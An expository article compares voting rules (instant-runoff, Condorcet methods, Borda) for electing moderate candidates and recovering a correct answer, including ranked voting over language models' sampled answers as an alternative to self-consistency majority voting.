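Real elections contain too few disagreements to show whether one rule favours centrists, so researchers have turned to simulations. The simulations in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, where short ballots nearly erased the advantage of Condorcet methods, rely on a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. Each state's voters stand on a line that is one unit long, and four of them, picked at random, are the candidates. The paper ran 100,000 such elections per state. The table shows how far the winner was from the median voter, on average, when most voters belonged to one of two opposing camps:

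| How voters behave | Instant-runoff | Condorcet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks all four candidates | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
| Voters leave distant candidates unranked | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
| Some also abstain, and all misjudge where candidates stand | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

The gap closes because the Condorcet winners become more extreme. Short ballots hardly affect the instant-runoff winners.

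The weight this result deserves depends on why voters leave candidates unranked. In the second row, voters rank only candidates within 0.26 of their own position, a cut-off that makes about a third of ballots name only one candidate, as in real elections. A voter at the far left would rank a candidate at −0.4 but leave out those at 0.2 and 0.4. The paper concedes that a real voter might rank all three to help keep out the candidate at 0.4. When voters instead shorten their ballots at random, more of the difference between the two methods remains in some states, including Michigan.

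In one set of Michigan simulations, instant-runoff and Condorcet methods picked different winners in about 35% of elections, even though their winners were about equally moderate on average. Instant-runoff elected more candidates who were in the centre or slightly left of it, and Condorcet methods elected more who were slightly right of it.

Under the conditions in the last row of the table, the Borda count was best at electing candidates close to the median voter in 21 states, and Bucklin voting was best in 29 (counting the District of Columbia as a state). Bucklin voting counts first places, then adds second places, then third, until a candidate has a majority. Instant-runoff was best only in Vermont, and Condorcet methods were not best in any state. But the simulated voters always vote sincerely, and Borda is the easiest of the common rules to manipulate, so its advantage might not hold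 in a real election.

### Letting the ballots choose the rule

Groups that can't agree on a rule could pick the one that gives the most consistent results. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, 2025) propose splitting the voters at random into two halves, applying each rule to both halves, and counting the pairs of candidates that the two results put in opposite orders. A tied pair counts as half a disagreement, since otherwise a rule that tied all the candidates would look perfectly consistent. After many random splits, the group picks the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

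Suppose 10 voters rank A>B>C, 10 rank A>C>B and 10 rank B>C>A, and the choice is between plurality and a "veto" rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Under plurality, A has 20 first places, B has 10 and C has none, and most random halves of the voters will produce the same order. Under the veto rule, every candidate has 10 last places, so if one half of the voters puts A above B, the other half must put B above A. The same is true of every other pair. The method therefore chooses plurality.

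Berker and colleagues repeatedly split the ballots from 25 American elections into halves and checked whether each voting rule ranked the candidates the same way in both. The elections took place from 2008 to 2012, and all were counted by instant-runoff. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave both halves the same ranking in every split, but it wasn't the same rule each time. In some elections, instant-runoff was the least consistent rule they tested.

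This is weaker evidence against instant-runoff than it seems, because the test compares whole rankings and a single-seat election needs only a winner. Instant-runoff may order the losing candidates differently in the two halves and still elect the same person. The test also measures only consistency, so a rule that reliably elects a candidate whom most voters rank last would do well on it.

When the method picks a rule after the votes are in, extra support for a candidate can change which rule it picks and make that candidate lose, even if every rule on the list is monotonic. The method seems more useful for reviewing a rule between elections. Formula One, for example, changed its points system in 2003 and 2010, and Berker and colleagues find that each change made the season's ranking of drivers more consistent.

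### Does it matter if failures are rare?

If the Condorcet winner loses 1.1% of elections without a first-round majority, a city that holds 20 such elections has about a one in five chance of this happening at least once. Oakland held 21 of them between 2010 and 2020.

One failure can also be enough to end the system, as happened in Burlington. Alaska had a failure in its first instant-runoff election but kept the method, narrowly, in 2024. Graham-Squire and McCune add that the importance of the office matters. Maine uses instant-runoff to award its presidential electoral votes, and a failure there would do far more damage than one in a city council race.

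The voters and candidates in all these elections also knew that instant-runoff would decide the winner, and they might have behaved differently under another rule. *Candidate Moderation* considers what Peltola and Palin might have done in August 2022 if Alaska had used a Condorcet method and polls had shown Begich ahead. They could have moved towards his positions, or asked their supporters to rank him last or to rank only their first choice. If about 8,500 more of Palin's supporters had ranked only her, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner.

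Voters don't always follow advice to rank only one candidate. Palin asked her supporters to rank only her, and 36% did, which is about the usual share for an American race with three candidates.

Alaska's 2026 election for governor suggests that campaigns may have some influence on whether voters rank a second choice. Republican candidates urged their supporters to rank every Republican. Huang (2026) reports in *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, published by FairVote, that more than 67% of voters who put a Republican first also ranked a second choice, compared with only 25% of those who put the Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, first. Huang credits the Republican message, but Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters also had less reason to rank anyone else, because he was a frontrunner and the only Democrat running.

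Candidates can also adapt by changing who is on the ballot. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, two candidates were named Dan Sullivan, one of them the Republican incumbent. By Huang's unofficial count, only 23% of the ballots that ranked the other Sullivan first would have ended up with the senator, and 34% with Peltola. The state did not transfer those votes because Peltola won a narrow majority of first-choice votes.

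Condorcet winners, which are now common, might also become rarer under a Condorcet method. *Candidate Moderation* raises the possibility that candidates would all move towards the median voter and become hard to tell apart. Contests between them could then be close enough for cycles to appear. The paper also raises the opposite possibility, that a third candidate would see no point in running and elections would shrink to two candidates. Nobody will know which is right until a government uses a Condorcet method to fill an important office.

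## If one answer is correct, which rule is most likely to find it?

Most comparisons so far have treated voting as a way to settle competing preferences. Llull wanted an election to find the right answer, and some votes still have that purpose. A jury has to decide whether the defendant committed the crime, and a panel of doctors wants the correct diagnosis. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes such ballots as noisy estimates of a truth that exists before anyone votes. The best rule is then the one most likely to recover that truth from the ballots.

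### Condorcet's jury theorem

When there are two options, majority rule can find the correct one very reliably. Suppose three voters each independently have a 60% chance of being right. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 such voters is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority's chance of being right keeps rising toward 100% as the number of such voters grows, provided the number is odd.

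The theorem requires each voter to be right more than half the time and the voters' errors to be independent. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that percentage.

With more than two options, a group can find the correct one even if each voter is usually wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reports Christian List and Robert Goodin's 2001 result that plurality voting becomes almost certain to pick the correct option as the number of voters grows, if every voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. For example, each voter could have a 30% chance of choosing the correct option and a 10% chance of choosing each of seven wrong ones.

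Ranked ballots are therefore most useful when there are few voters, or when one wrong answer is especially tempting. Suppose 45% of voters put the tempting answer first, 40% put the correct one first, and 15% put something else first. Plurality picks the tempting answer no matter how many people vote. If everyone who doesn't put the correct answer first ranks it second, it beats the tempting one by 55 to 45, and a Condorcet method picks it.

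### A model of voters who make mistakes

To compare ranked rules, we need an assumption about how voters make mistakes. In Condorcet's model, which statisticians call the Mallows model, the candidates have a true order from best to worst. A voter compares each pair separately and orders it correctly with the same probability p, which is more than one half. If the results contain a cycle, the voter starts again and repeats the comparisons until the results form a ranking.

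Suppose each voter ranks any two candidates in the correct order with probability p, where p is above 1/2. Each additional pair on which a ballot agrees with the true order multiplies that ballot's probability by q = p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 if p is 0.6. If voters err independently, the probability of all the ballots together is proportional to q raised to the number of pairwise votes that agree with the true order. If no order was more likely than another before the vote, the most likely true order is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. This is the Kemeny-Young order, and it doesn't depend on the value of p. Young worked this out from Condorcet's obscure text two centuries later, in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988).

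*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves that Kemeny-Young also needs the fewest ballots to recover the whole order with a given confidence. The number it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, while the number plurality needs grows exponentially. Plurality has trouble ranking the weakest candidates. With ten candidates and p = 0.6, the worst comes first on 0.9% of ballots and the second worst on 1.3%, so it takes a great many ballots to tell them apart.

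### The best candidate may not top the most likely order

Often only the winner matters. The probability that a candidate is the best is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders that rank that candidate first, so the candidate at the top of the most likely order may not be the most likely to be best.

Take eight ballots: three a>b>c, two b>c>a and three c>a>b. Majorities prefer a to b by 6 to 2, b to c by 5 to 3, and c to a by 5 to 3, which is a cycle. Each possible true order agrees with this many of the 24 pairwise votes:

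| Best candidate | Orders and agreeing votes | Likelihood | Chance of being best if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a>b>c 14, a>c>b 12 | q¹⁴ + q¹² | 44% |
| b | b>c>a 12, b>a>c 10 | q¹² + q¹⁰ | 20% |
| c | c>a>b 14, c>b>a 10 | q¹⁴ + q¹⁰ | 36% |

Since q is greater than 1, a is always more likely than c to be best. The Borda count elects a, with 9 points to 8 for c and 7 for b, and so does reciprocal-rank scoring, with 5.17 points to 5 for c and 4.5 for b. Instant-runoff eliminates b, which has only two first places, and then elects c over a by 5 to 3. Kemeny-Young, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all produce a tie between a and c.

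Candidate a is more likely than c to be the best, even though five of the eight voters prefer c to a, because the best candidate has to be better than both of the others. Candidate a receives nine pairwise votes in total against its two rivals, and c receives eight against its own.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, use these eight ballots to explain instant-runoff. They ask a language model the same question several times, have it rank the possible answers each time, and count each ranking as a ballot. They illustrate Borda and reciprocal-rank scoring with other ballots, and they say the three rules can disagree but don't mention that the rules do so on these ballots. If the model's errors followed Condorcet's pattern, instant-runoff would have picked the less likely answer. The difference in probability would be small if the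 responses were accurate. With p = 0.8, a has a 49.8% chance of being best and c has 47.1%.

### When Borda is the best estimate

The likelihood that a candidate is best is the product of two factors. The first is q raised to the candidate's Borda score, which counts the pairwise votes in their favour. The second is the sum of the likelihoods of all possible orders of the remaining candidates, which is larger when voters agree more about those candidates. If p is barely above one half, the second factor is almost the same for every candidate, so the Borda winner is the most likely to be best. If p is close to 1, the single most likely order outweighs the rest, so the candidate at the top of the Kemeny-Young order is the most likely to be best.

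The nine ballots that Saari's supporters and critics read differently show the change. In that profile the Borda count elects A, by 11 points to 10, but B is the Condorcet winner. The likelihood is q¹⁶ + q¹⁵ for A and q¹⁷ + q¹² for B. A is more likely to be best if p is below about 0.594, and B is more likely above that. In this model, then, the dispute comes down to how good the voters are. (The same ballots are a counterexample to a remark by Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, that the Borda and Kemeny-Young winners always coincide with three candidates.)

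The threshold also depends on the number of voters. If 900 people vote in the same proportions as those nine, A is more likely to be best only if p is below 0.501. Borda's advantage as an estimator is therefore limited to small groups of poor judges.

Young identified the case for Borda in 1988, and his abstract corrects Condorcet's claim that a majority winner is always the most likely to be best. His treatment of the extreme cases rested on an example that Elkind and Shah think is flawed. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah supplied the proofs in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012). For any fixed number of voters and candidates, the candidate most likely to be best is always a Borda winner if p, the probability that a voter ranks two candidates correctly, is above one half but close enough to it. Their proof guarantees this only for values of p extremely close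 to one half, within 0.00000002 for eight voters and three candidates.

The case for minimax is weaker. With three candidates, it always picks the top of the Kemeny-Young order, because each candidate in a cycle loses exactly once and both methods set aside the narrowest win. Minimax is therefore the right choice for three candidates when p is close to 1, but it may not be for four. In the 21-voter example where the Condorcet methods disagreed, minimax elects Z and Kemeny-Young elects W. Z is the most likely to be best if p is below about 0.55, and W is if p is above that.

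Elkind and Shah also consider the case where the true comparisons between candidates can form a cycle, as they might if candidates differ on several qualities. They define the best candidate as the one who truly beats every other. If voters are accurate, the candidate most likely to be best is the one whose defeats have the smallest total margin, a rule that Tideman proposed separately from ranked pairs. In the 21-voter example this is Z, whose defeats total 3 votes, compared with 6 for W. So even when voters are very accurate, the rule most likely to find the best candidate depends on what kind of truth they are judging.

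### How much the choice of rule matters

In simulations with ten candidates and ten voters, Procaccia and colleagues tested how well different rules pick a shortlist that includes the best candidate. With p = 0.55, the Borda count did much better than Kemeny-Young, minimax, Copeland and plurality, and almost as well as the best possible method. With p = 0.6 its lead was smaller, because most of the rules did very well. Finding the best possible shortlist is NP-hard, while Borda scores are easy to add up.

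The motivating example was EteRNA, an online game in which players propose designs for RNA molecules and vote on which ones a laboratory should make. Since the laboratory can test several designs, the vote only has to put one great design on the list. If the votes are noisy enough, the designs with the highest Borda scores make the best list for this purpose, and they are also the most likely to be the true top group.

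With many independent voters, the choice of rule hardly matters. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) simulated 1,000 voters ranking seven alternatives, and Borda and Copeland recovered the true order almost equally well across values of p from about 0.53 to 0.77.

In small groups, it helps to know whether p affects the answer. Elkind and Shah propose a rule that returns every candidate who is most likely to be the best for at least one value of p. For the eight ballots it returns only a, and for the nine ballots it returns A and B. In their simulations with five or seven voters and an equal number of candidates, it returned a single candidate more than 80% of the time. A panel could use the rule as a check and look for more evidence when it returns two names.

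### Which rules can be a best estimate at all

Condorcet's model is one account of how voters err, and a rule that does badly under it might be ideal under another. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore ask which rules give the best estimate of the correct answer under at least one model. They require that ballots be independent given the correct answer, and that every voter have the same error probabilities. Without independence, every rule would qualify, because a model could give zero probability to every set of ballots on which the rule gets the wrong answer.

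| Rule | Best estimate of the winner | Best estimate of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda and other points by position | Under some model | Under some model |
| Instant-runoff | Never | Under some model |
| Kemeny-Young | Never | Under some model |
| Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs, Bucklin | Never | Never |

(Kemeny-Young is not in their classification, but its place follows from Young's result and from the test below.)

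Any rule that awards points by position gives the best estimate of the true winner under some model of how people vote. In one such model, each extra point that a ballot gives the true winner doubles that ballot's probability. The probability of the full set of ballots is then proportional to 2 raised to the true winner's total score, so the candidate with the highest score is the best estimate.

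The negative results rely on merging electorates. If a candidate is the best estimate from each of two sets of ballots, that candidate must also be the best estimate from the combined ballots, because independent probabilities multiply. A rule that can elect a candidate in two separate electorates but not in the merged one therefore cannot always pick the best estimate. Suppose 3 voters rank c>a>b, 4 rank a>b>c and 6 rank b>a>c. Instant-runoff eliminates c and elects a by 7 to 6. In a second electorate with b and c swapped, a wins again. In the merged electorate, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so instant-runoff eliminates a first.

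This is the reinforcement test again. Berker and colleagues point out that, by Young's theorem on merging electorates, a rule that treats all candidates alike and satisfies a continuity condition can give the best estimate of a winner only if it awards points by position.

This result is consistent with the nine-ballot example, in which the most likely best candidate changes with p and isn't always the Borda winner. Condorcet's voters are judging a whole order, so even if we know who is best, their ballots all depend on the unknown order of the other candidates. The ballots therefore aren't independent in the sense that Conitzer and Sandholm require.

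Having a model is only a weak point in a rule's favour, because the model may be absurd. Under plurality's model, a voter who doesn't rank the correct answer first is as likely to rank it last as second. Under instant-runoff's model, a ballot is less likely if it ranks a candidate above everyone who is truly better, and the reduction for the worst candidate must outweigh any number of smaller mistakes. The models for Borda and Condorcet are more believable. In Borda's, each place higher that a ballot ranks the correct answer doubles the ballot's probability. In Condorcet's, every comparison has the same probability p of being right, but voters who produce a cycle start again, so their finished ballots reverse the best and worst candidates less often than the best and second best.

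### Shared errors

Independence is the condition that real voters are least likely to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they may still have read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the jury theorem that allows for shared evidence. Adding voters still helps, but the majority's chance of being right approaches only the chance that the shared evidence points the right way (plus half the chance that it is neutral). If the evidence misleads people in one case out of five, the majority will be wrong in those cases, even with a million voters.

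*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by language models, calculates how correlated errors reduce the accuracy of a three-voter majority. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the study's formula gives the majority an accuracy of 64.8% with no correlation, 62.6% with a correlation of 0.2, 60.8% with 0.5, and 60% if the voters always agree. Majority voting among its three models was 59.9% accurate, close to that last case, whereas independent errors would have given 64.9%.

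When voters' errors are correlated, adding more voters can improve the majority's accuracy only up to a limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this limit for voters whose judgments combine a common signal with a private one. If each voter is right 60% of the time and the correlation between their judgments is 0.25, no number of voters can raise the majority's accuracy above about 69%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a similar model and finds that shared errors can also change how many votes a committee should require before it acts.

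Shared errors can also change which candidate is most likely to be best. If they make all eight ballots in the example equally less informative, q moves closer to 1 and a stays ahead of c. But if the three a>b>c voters all relied on one source, so that their ballots amount to a single judgment, c has a 61% chance of being best (with p = 0.6) and a has 17%. If the three c>a>b voters shared a source instead, a would still be the most likely to be best. The ballots are the same in every case, so no counting rule can distinguish between them.

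Some kinds of dependence between voters reduce accuracy less than others. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, study voters who influence the people they are connected to, and find a family of rules that still recovers the truth in large networks without information about who is connected to whom. Influence between neighbours can presumably average out over a large network, unlike a mistake in evidence that everyone has seen.

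### Unequal skill

Adding weaker voters can make a group less accurate. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time. In one test, 15 language models voting on questions of Colombian law scored below the best single model, although *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes this to shared errors.

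In Condorcet's model, a ballot's weight should depend on the voter's accuracy. Each time a voter with accuracy p agrees with a proposed ranking about a pair of candidates, that ranking's likelihood is p/(1 − p) times what it would be if the voter had disagreed. This factor is 9 for a 90% voter and 1.5 for a 60% voter, so one 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters but not six. The standard rules count all ballots equally. Weighting them requires knowing each voter's accuracy, which might be estimated from earlier questions with known answers.

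When the result is close, a very small difference in voters' skill can change which candidate is most likely to be best. If the three c>a>b voters in the example order 61% of pairs correctly and the other five 60%, c becomes slightly more likely to be best than a. Borda has an advantage over instant-runoff on these ballots if the voters are equally skilled, but nobody could measure skill precisely enough to rely on that advantage.

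Several ballots from one voter share that voter's bias, and each adds its own random error. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, 2014) models teams of Go-playing programs this way. Many votes from one program average out the random error but keep the bias, so they help less than the same number of votes from equally good programs with different biases.

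## Does ranked voting beat a majority vote over one model's answers?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it picks its words partly at random. Self-consistency uses this by sampling several responses and returning the most frequent answer. Each response is in effect a ballot naming one answer, so this is plurality voting, although papers on language models usually call it majority voting. With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

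A majority vote works well when wrong answers differ from one another. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), 8 of 20 responses to a question are correct, and the vote uses nine of the 20, picked at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong responses give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they give 12 different answers, because two correct responses are then enough to win.

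If a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes a majority vote more likely to return it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option graduate-level science questions. A vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a great deal on a few questions.

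### What a second choice can add

Ranked voting can select the right answer where a majority vote would miss it, if many of the responses that get the question wrong rank that answer second. Wang and colleagues ask the model for rankings for this reason.

One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what people do when they dance for fun and not for elegance. The options are A "falling down", B "trip", C "fall down", D "move around" and E "celebrate", and the test's answer is D. Eight responses from one model gave these rankings:

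| Responses | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A>E>D>C>B |
| 1 | A>D>E>C>B |
| 2 | D>E>A>C>B |
| 2 | E>D>A>C>B |
| 1 | B>D>E>C>A |

Plurality elects A with three first-place votes. Instant-runoff eliminates C and then B, whose one ballot goes to D. E then has the fewest votes and drops out, and D beats A by 5 to 3.

This result depends on a single ballot, though Wang and colleagues present it as a success for instant-runoff. If the response that put B first had ranked E second and D third, E would have won. The other two rules in the study leave D and E tied. Each has 24 points under the Borda count, against 20 for A, and 4.67 points under reciprocal-rank scoring, against 4.53 for A. The rankings do show that A is a poor choice, since five of the eight responses rank D above A and five rank E above A.

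### The experiment

Wang and colleagues showed each model eight worked examples before the question. Each example discussed the possible answers and then ranked them by likelihood. The researchers wrote a template and had a language model generate further examples from it, with a little human checking. They then sampled eight responses per question and combined the rankings using instant-runoff, Borda count and reciprocal rank.

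Three of the six tests were multiple-choice: CommonsenseQA (1,221 questions), the school science questions of ARC-Challenge (1,172) and the algebra problems of AQUA-RAT (254). The other three tests were Date Understanding (369), Word Unscrambling (300) and WikiData (300), which asks the model to complete a factual sentence. These tests had no fixed options, so the model listed its own candidates, usually four or five.

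When answers tied, the researchers chose the one the model had assigned the highest probability. For the two OpenAI models, they asked the model to choose among the tied answers. They broke ties in the majority vote the same way.

The table gives each model's average accuracy over the six tests with a majority vote, and the gain in percentage points from each ranked rule:

| Model | Majority vote | Instant-runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
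|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.66% | +2.90 | +2.28 | +2.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.47% | +2.76 | +2.20 | +3.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.13% | +4.63 | +4.59 | +4.95 |
| Phi-3-4B | 67.73% | +1.61 | +0.90 | +1.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.03% | +1.95 | +1.87 | +2.05 |
| Phi-3-7B | 71.35% | +1.49 | +0.86 | +1.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.04% | +3.21 | +2.68 | +3.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.45% | +2.10 | +1.86 | +1.95 |
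| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.36% | +4.94 | +4.85 | +5.33 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.93% | +0.48 | +0.16 | +0.37 |

Every ranked rule beat majority voting on average for every model. The gain was tiny for GPT-4-turbo, the strongest of the ten models. Instant-runoff gave it 24 more correct answers out of 3,616, 20 of them in ARC-Challenge. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is as strong as the leading models of 2026.

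The choice among the three rules matters much less than the choice between ranked and majority voting. The three rules differ by less than a point for every model except Llama-3.2-3B. However, Borda scores lowest for all ten models, which is unlikely to be chance even though the models answered the same questions.

One probable reason is that Borda is the only one of the three that can overrule a clear majority on the multiple-choice tests. Suppose five of eight responses put A first among five options. Instant-runoff elects A immediately. Under reciprocal rank, A scores at least 5 + 3/5 = 5.6 points, while a rival can score at most 5.5, from three first places and five second places. Under Borda, that rival would beat A by 27 to 20 if the other three responses put A last. Borda can even reject an answer that six of the eight responses put first.

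That is an advantage only if the lower rankings are informative, and they may not be. One of the worked examples asks which home entertainment equipment needs a cable. Its explanation describes "substation" and "radio shack" as unrelated to home entertainment, yet its ranking places both above "cabinet". A model that imitates such examples will fill the lower places more or less arbitrarily, and Borda gives the step from fourth to fifth place as much weight as the step from first to second.

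### Is it the ranking or the prompt?

The ranked method counts the ballots differently from the baseline, and it also prompts the model to consider several answers before choosing one. The second change could improve the responses even if nobody used the rankings.

Wang and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA and WikiData with Llama-3-8B. They used only the top-ranked answer from a single response to each question. The ranking prompt gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary prompt and did worse on WikiData. They concluded that the gain comes from the voting.

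However, another of their experiments varied the number of candidates in each response from one to five. On WikiData, the ranked method beat majority voting even with one candidate per response. A ballot with one name is a plurality ballot, so that gain cannot have come from the rankings and must have come from the prompt or from chance.

The two results could both hold if the new prompt doesn't improve individual responses but makes their errors more varied, which would help a vote. Chance is also a serious possibility, since each WikiData question is worth a third of a point and Llama-3-8B's full gain there was at most two questions. The CommonsenseQA results are better evidence that the rankings matter, because the method needed two candidates per response to beat the baseline there, and all three rules beat it with four.

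The largest gains seem to come from the prompt. On Word Unscrambling, Llama-3-8B scored 24.0% with majority voting, 35.0% with instant-runoff, and 35.3% with both Borda and reciprocal rank. It scored 34.7% with a fourth rule, which counts the top two answers on each ballot equally. Since four such different rules all add about 11 points, the ballots themselves have probably improved. On AQUA-RAT, where the models gain less, the fourth rule did worse than majority voting for three of the four models tested with it. GPT-3.5-turbo gained about 11 points on Date Understanding and 12 to 13 on Word Unscrambling under every ranked rule, and those two tests account for at least three-quarters of its average gain.

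A cleaner comparison would count only the first places in the ranked responses and compare the result with the ranked rules on all six tests. The difference in results would measure how much the lower rankings contribute.

Ties are another possible source of the gain. On CommonsenseQA, majority voting tied on 5.1% of questions, instant-runoff on 3.8%, Borda on 4.4% and reciprocal rank on 2.3%. (The paper says that Borda ties less often than instant-runoff, but it tied more often on this test.) Reciprocal rank had about 34 fewer ties than majority voting, and Llama-3-8B answered eight more questions correctly with it. Better tie-breaking could account for all eight. If so, the second and third choices would be useful mainly for breaking ties.

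More responses also reduce ties, but they take more compute. On CommonsenseQA, eight ranked responses beat a majority vote over 12 or more ordinary ones. This comparison somewhat favours the ranked method, because a response that discusses and ranks every option is probably longer.

### Questions without fixed options

In an election, everyone chooses from the same list of candidates. When a model writes its own candidates, two responses may give the same answer in different words. Suppose the right answer to a question is 1 December 2019, and eight responses rank their candidates as follows:

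| Responses | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 December 2019 | 12/01/2019 |
| 2 | 12/01/2019 | 2 December 2019 |
| 2 | 1 December 2019 | 2 December 2019 |
| 1 | 3 December 2019 | 12/01/2019 |

A program that compares the answers as strings of text counts "12/01/2019" and "1 December 2019" as different answers, so the wrong date, 2 December, wins the plurality vote with three first places. If the program counted them as one answer, the right date would win with four.

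Instant-runoff resists clones, but it doesn't solve the problem here. It eliminates 3 December first, and that ballot goes to "12/01/2019", which now has three votes. It eliminates "1 December 2019" next, and those two ballots go to the wrong date, which wins 5 to 3. Clone resistance depends on every voter ranking the clones next to each other, but each of these responses lists only one wording. The program has to merge the wordings before the count, whichever rule it uses.

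Merging answers is easy for numbers and dates but harder for free text. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) looked for stretches of text shared by several responses and counted how many responses contained each one. Universal self-consistency instead shows the model all its responses and asks it to pick the most consistent one, so no program has to match the answers.

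Responses may also list different candidates, which makes them truncated ballots. Wang and colleagues give m Borda points to the first answer in a list of m and 1 point to the last, but they give no rule for an answer that some responses leave out. If m is each list's own length, this is the modified Borda count, which gives short lists less influence. Other conventions can elect a different answer. Reciprocal rank avoids part of the problem because first place is worth 1 point on a list of any length.

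A program must also be able to read the ballot. *Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options, that a model answered eight times. Three responses contained no readable answer, three gave A, one gave F and one gave the correct answer, J. The majority vote chose A. The unreadable responses might have held votes for J, but the only way to find out would be to repair their format. This risk is probably larger for ranked ballots, because the program has more text to read correctly.

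### Other ways to overrule the most common answer

Most later work keeps one answer per response and also uses other information, such as the model's confidence or the text of its reasoning.

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, let groups of one model's responses pass votes to one another. They drew 128 responses per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer and keeps more of its vote if its eight responses agree. It passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. Those groups pass on part of what they receive, and this repeats until every vote has been assigned to an answer.

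On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, delegation scored 42.2% and majority voting 40.7%. In one philosophy question, ten groups chose D and six chose the correct answer, I. The groups that chose D gave unrelated arguments, while those that chose I gave similar ones. More than half of the weight that the D groups passed on went to groups that had chosen I, and answer I won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

Sakai and colleagues also derive a condition for such reversals. Suppose k voters support A, a smaller number m support B, and n = k + m. For each side, let r be the weight its voters pass on divided by the weight they keep, and let λ be the share of the passed weight that crosses to the other side. If all voters on a side behave alike, B wins when

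n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m.

In the philosophy question, the left side is 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or about 5.4, and the right side is 4. The formula doesn't account for which answer is correct. If a model is more consistent when it is wrong, delegation makes the result worse, as happened with an engineering question in the paper.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to majority voting because the baseline counts the choices of the 16 groups instead of all 128 responses and marks every tie as wrong. On one economics question the groups split 8 to 8, so the baseline was marked wrong, while delegation picked the right answer. Some of the 1.5-point gain may come from breaking ties.

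Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small program to rank the candidate answers. Here "ranking" means that the program puts the answers in order, while each response still names only one. The program uses five features:

- the length of the answer
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
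- how well the steps of the reasoning fit together
- how often different responses reach the answer through similar steps

With 99 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B, the program's accuracy was higher than majority voting's by 6.8% on the factual questions of PopQA, 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on the mathematics problems of MATH-500. These are relative gains, so an 8% gain on an accuracy of 50% would be four percentage points. On PopQA, the program was more accurate with 18 responses than majority voting was with 99.

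The program needs training questions with known answers, but the ranked rules don't. Versions trained on PopQA or HotpotQA did much worse on mathematics. Answer length was one of the two most useful features on the factual tests, which suggests that the program partly learns what a typical correct answer looks like in each test. Marina and colleagues tested only small models and say they don't know whether the method works for larger ones.

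*Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) applies Condorcet's idea of pairwise contests. Ordinary responses don't rank the answers, so the method compares the model's confidence in each response, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words.

To compare two answers A and B, the method pairs every response that gives A with every response that gives B. B's edge is the share of pairs in which its response is more confident, minus the share in which A's is. An answer's final score is its number of votes multiplied by e raised to the power of its edge. If A has five votes and B has three, there are 15 pairs, and B wins if its response is more confident in at least ten of them. With more than two answers, each answer's edge is an average over its rivals, with more weight for rivals that have more votes.

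Across 33 combinations of models and tests, the method added about two percentage points on average to the accuracy of several kinds of voting. With 32 responses per question from Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 81.5% with majority voting to 86.7%, and on GPQA Diamond from 63.2% to 65.0%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain there is only about one and a half problems. Hua and colleagues also tried Copeland's method and minimax on the same comparisons, and these generally beat ordinary voting too.

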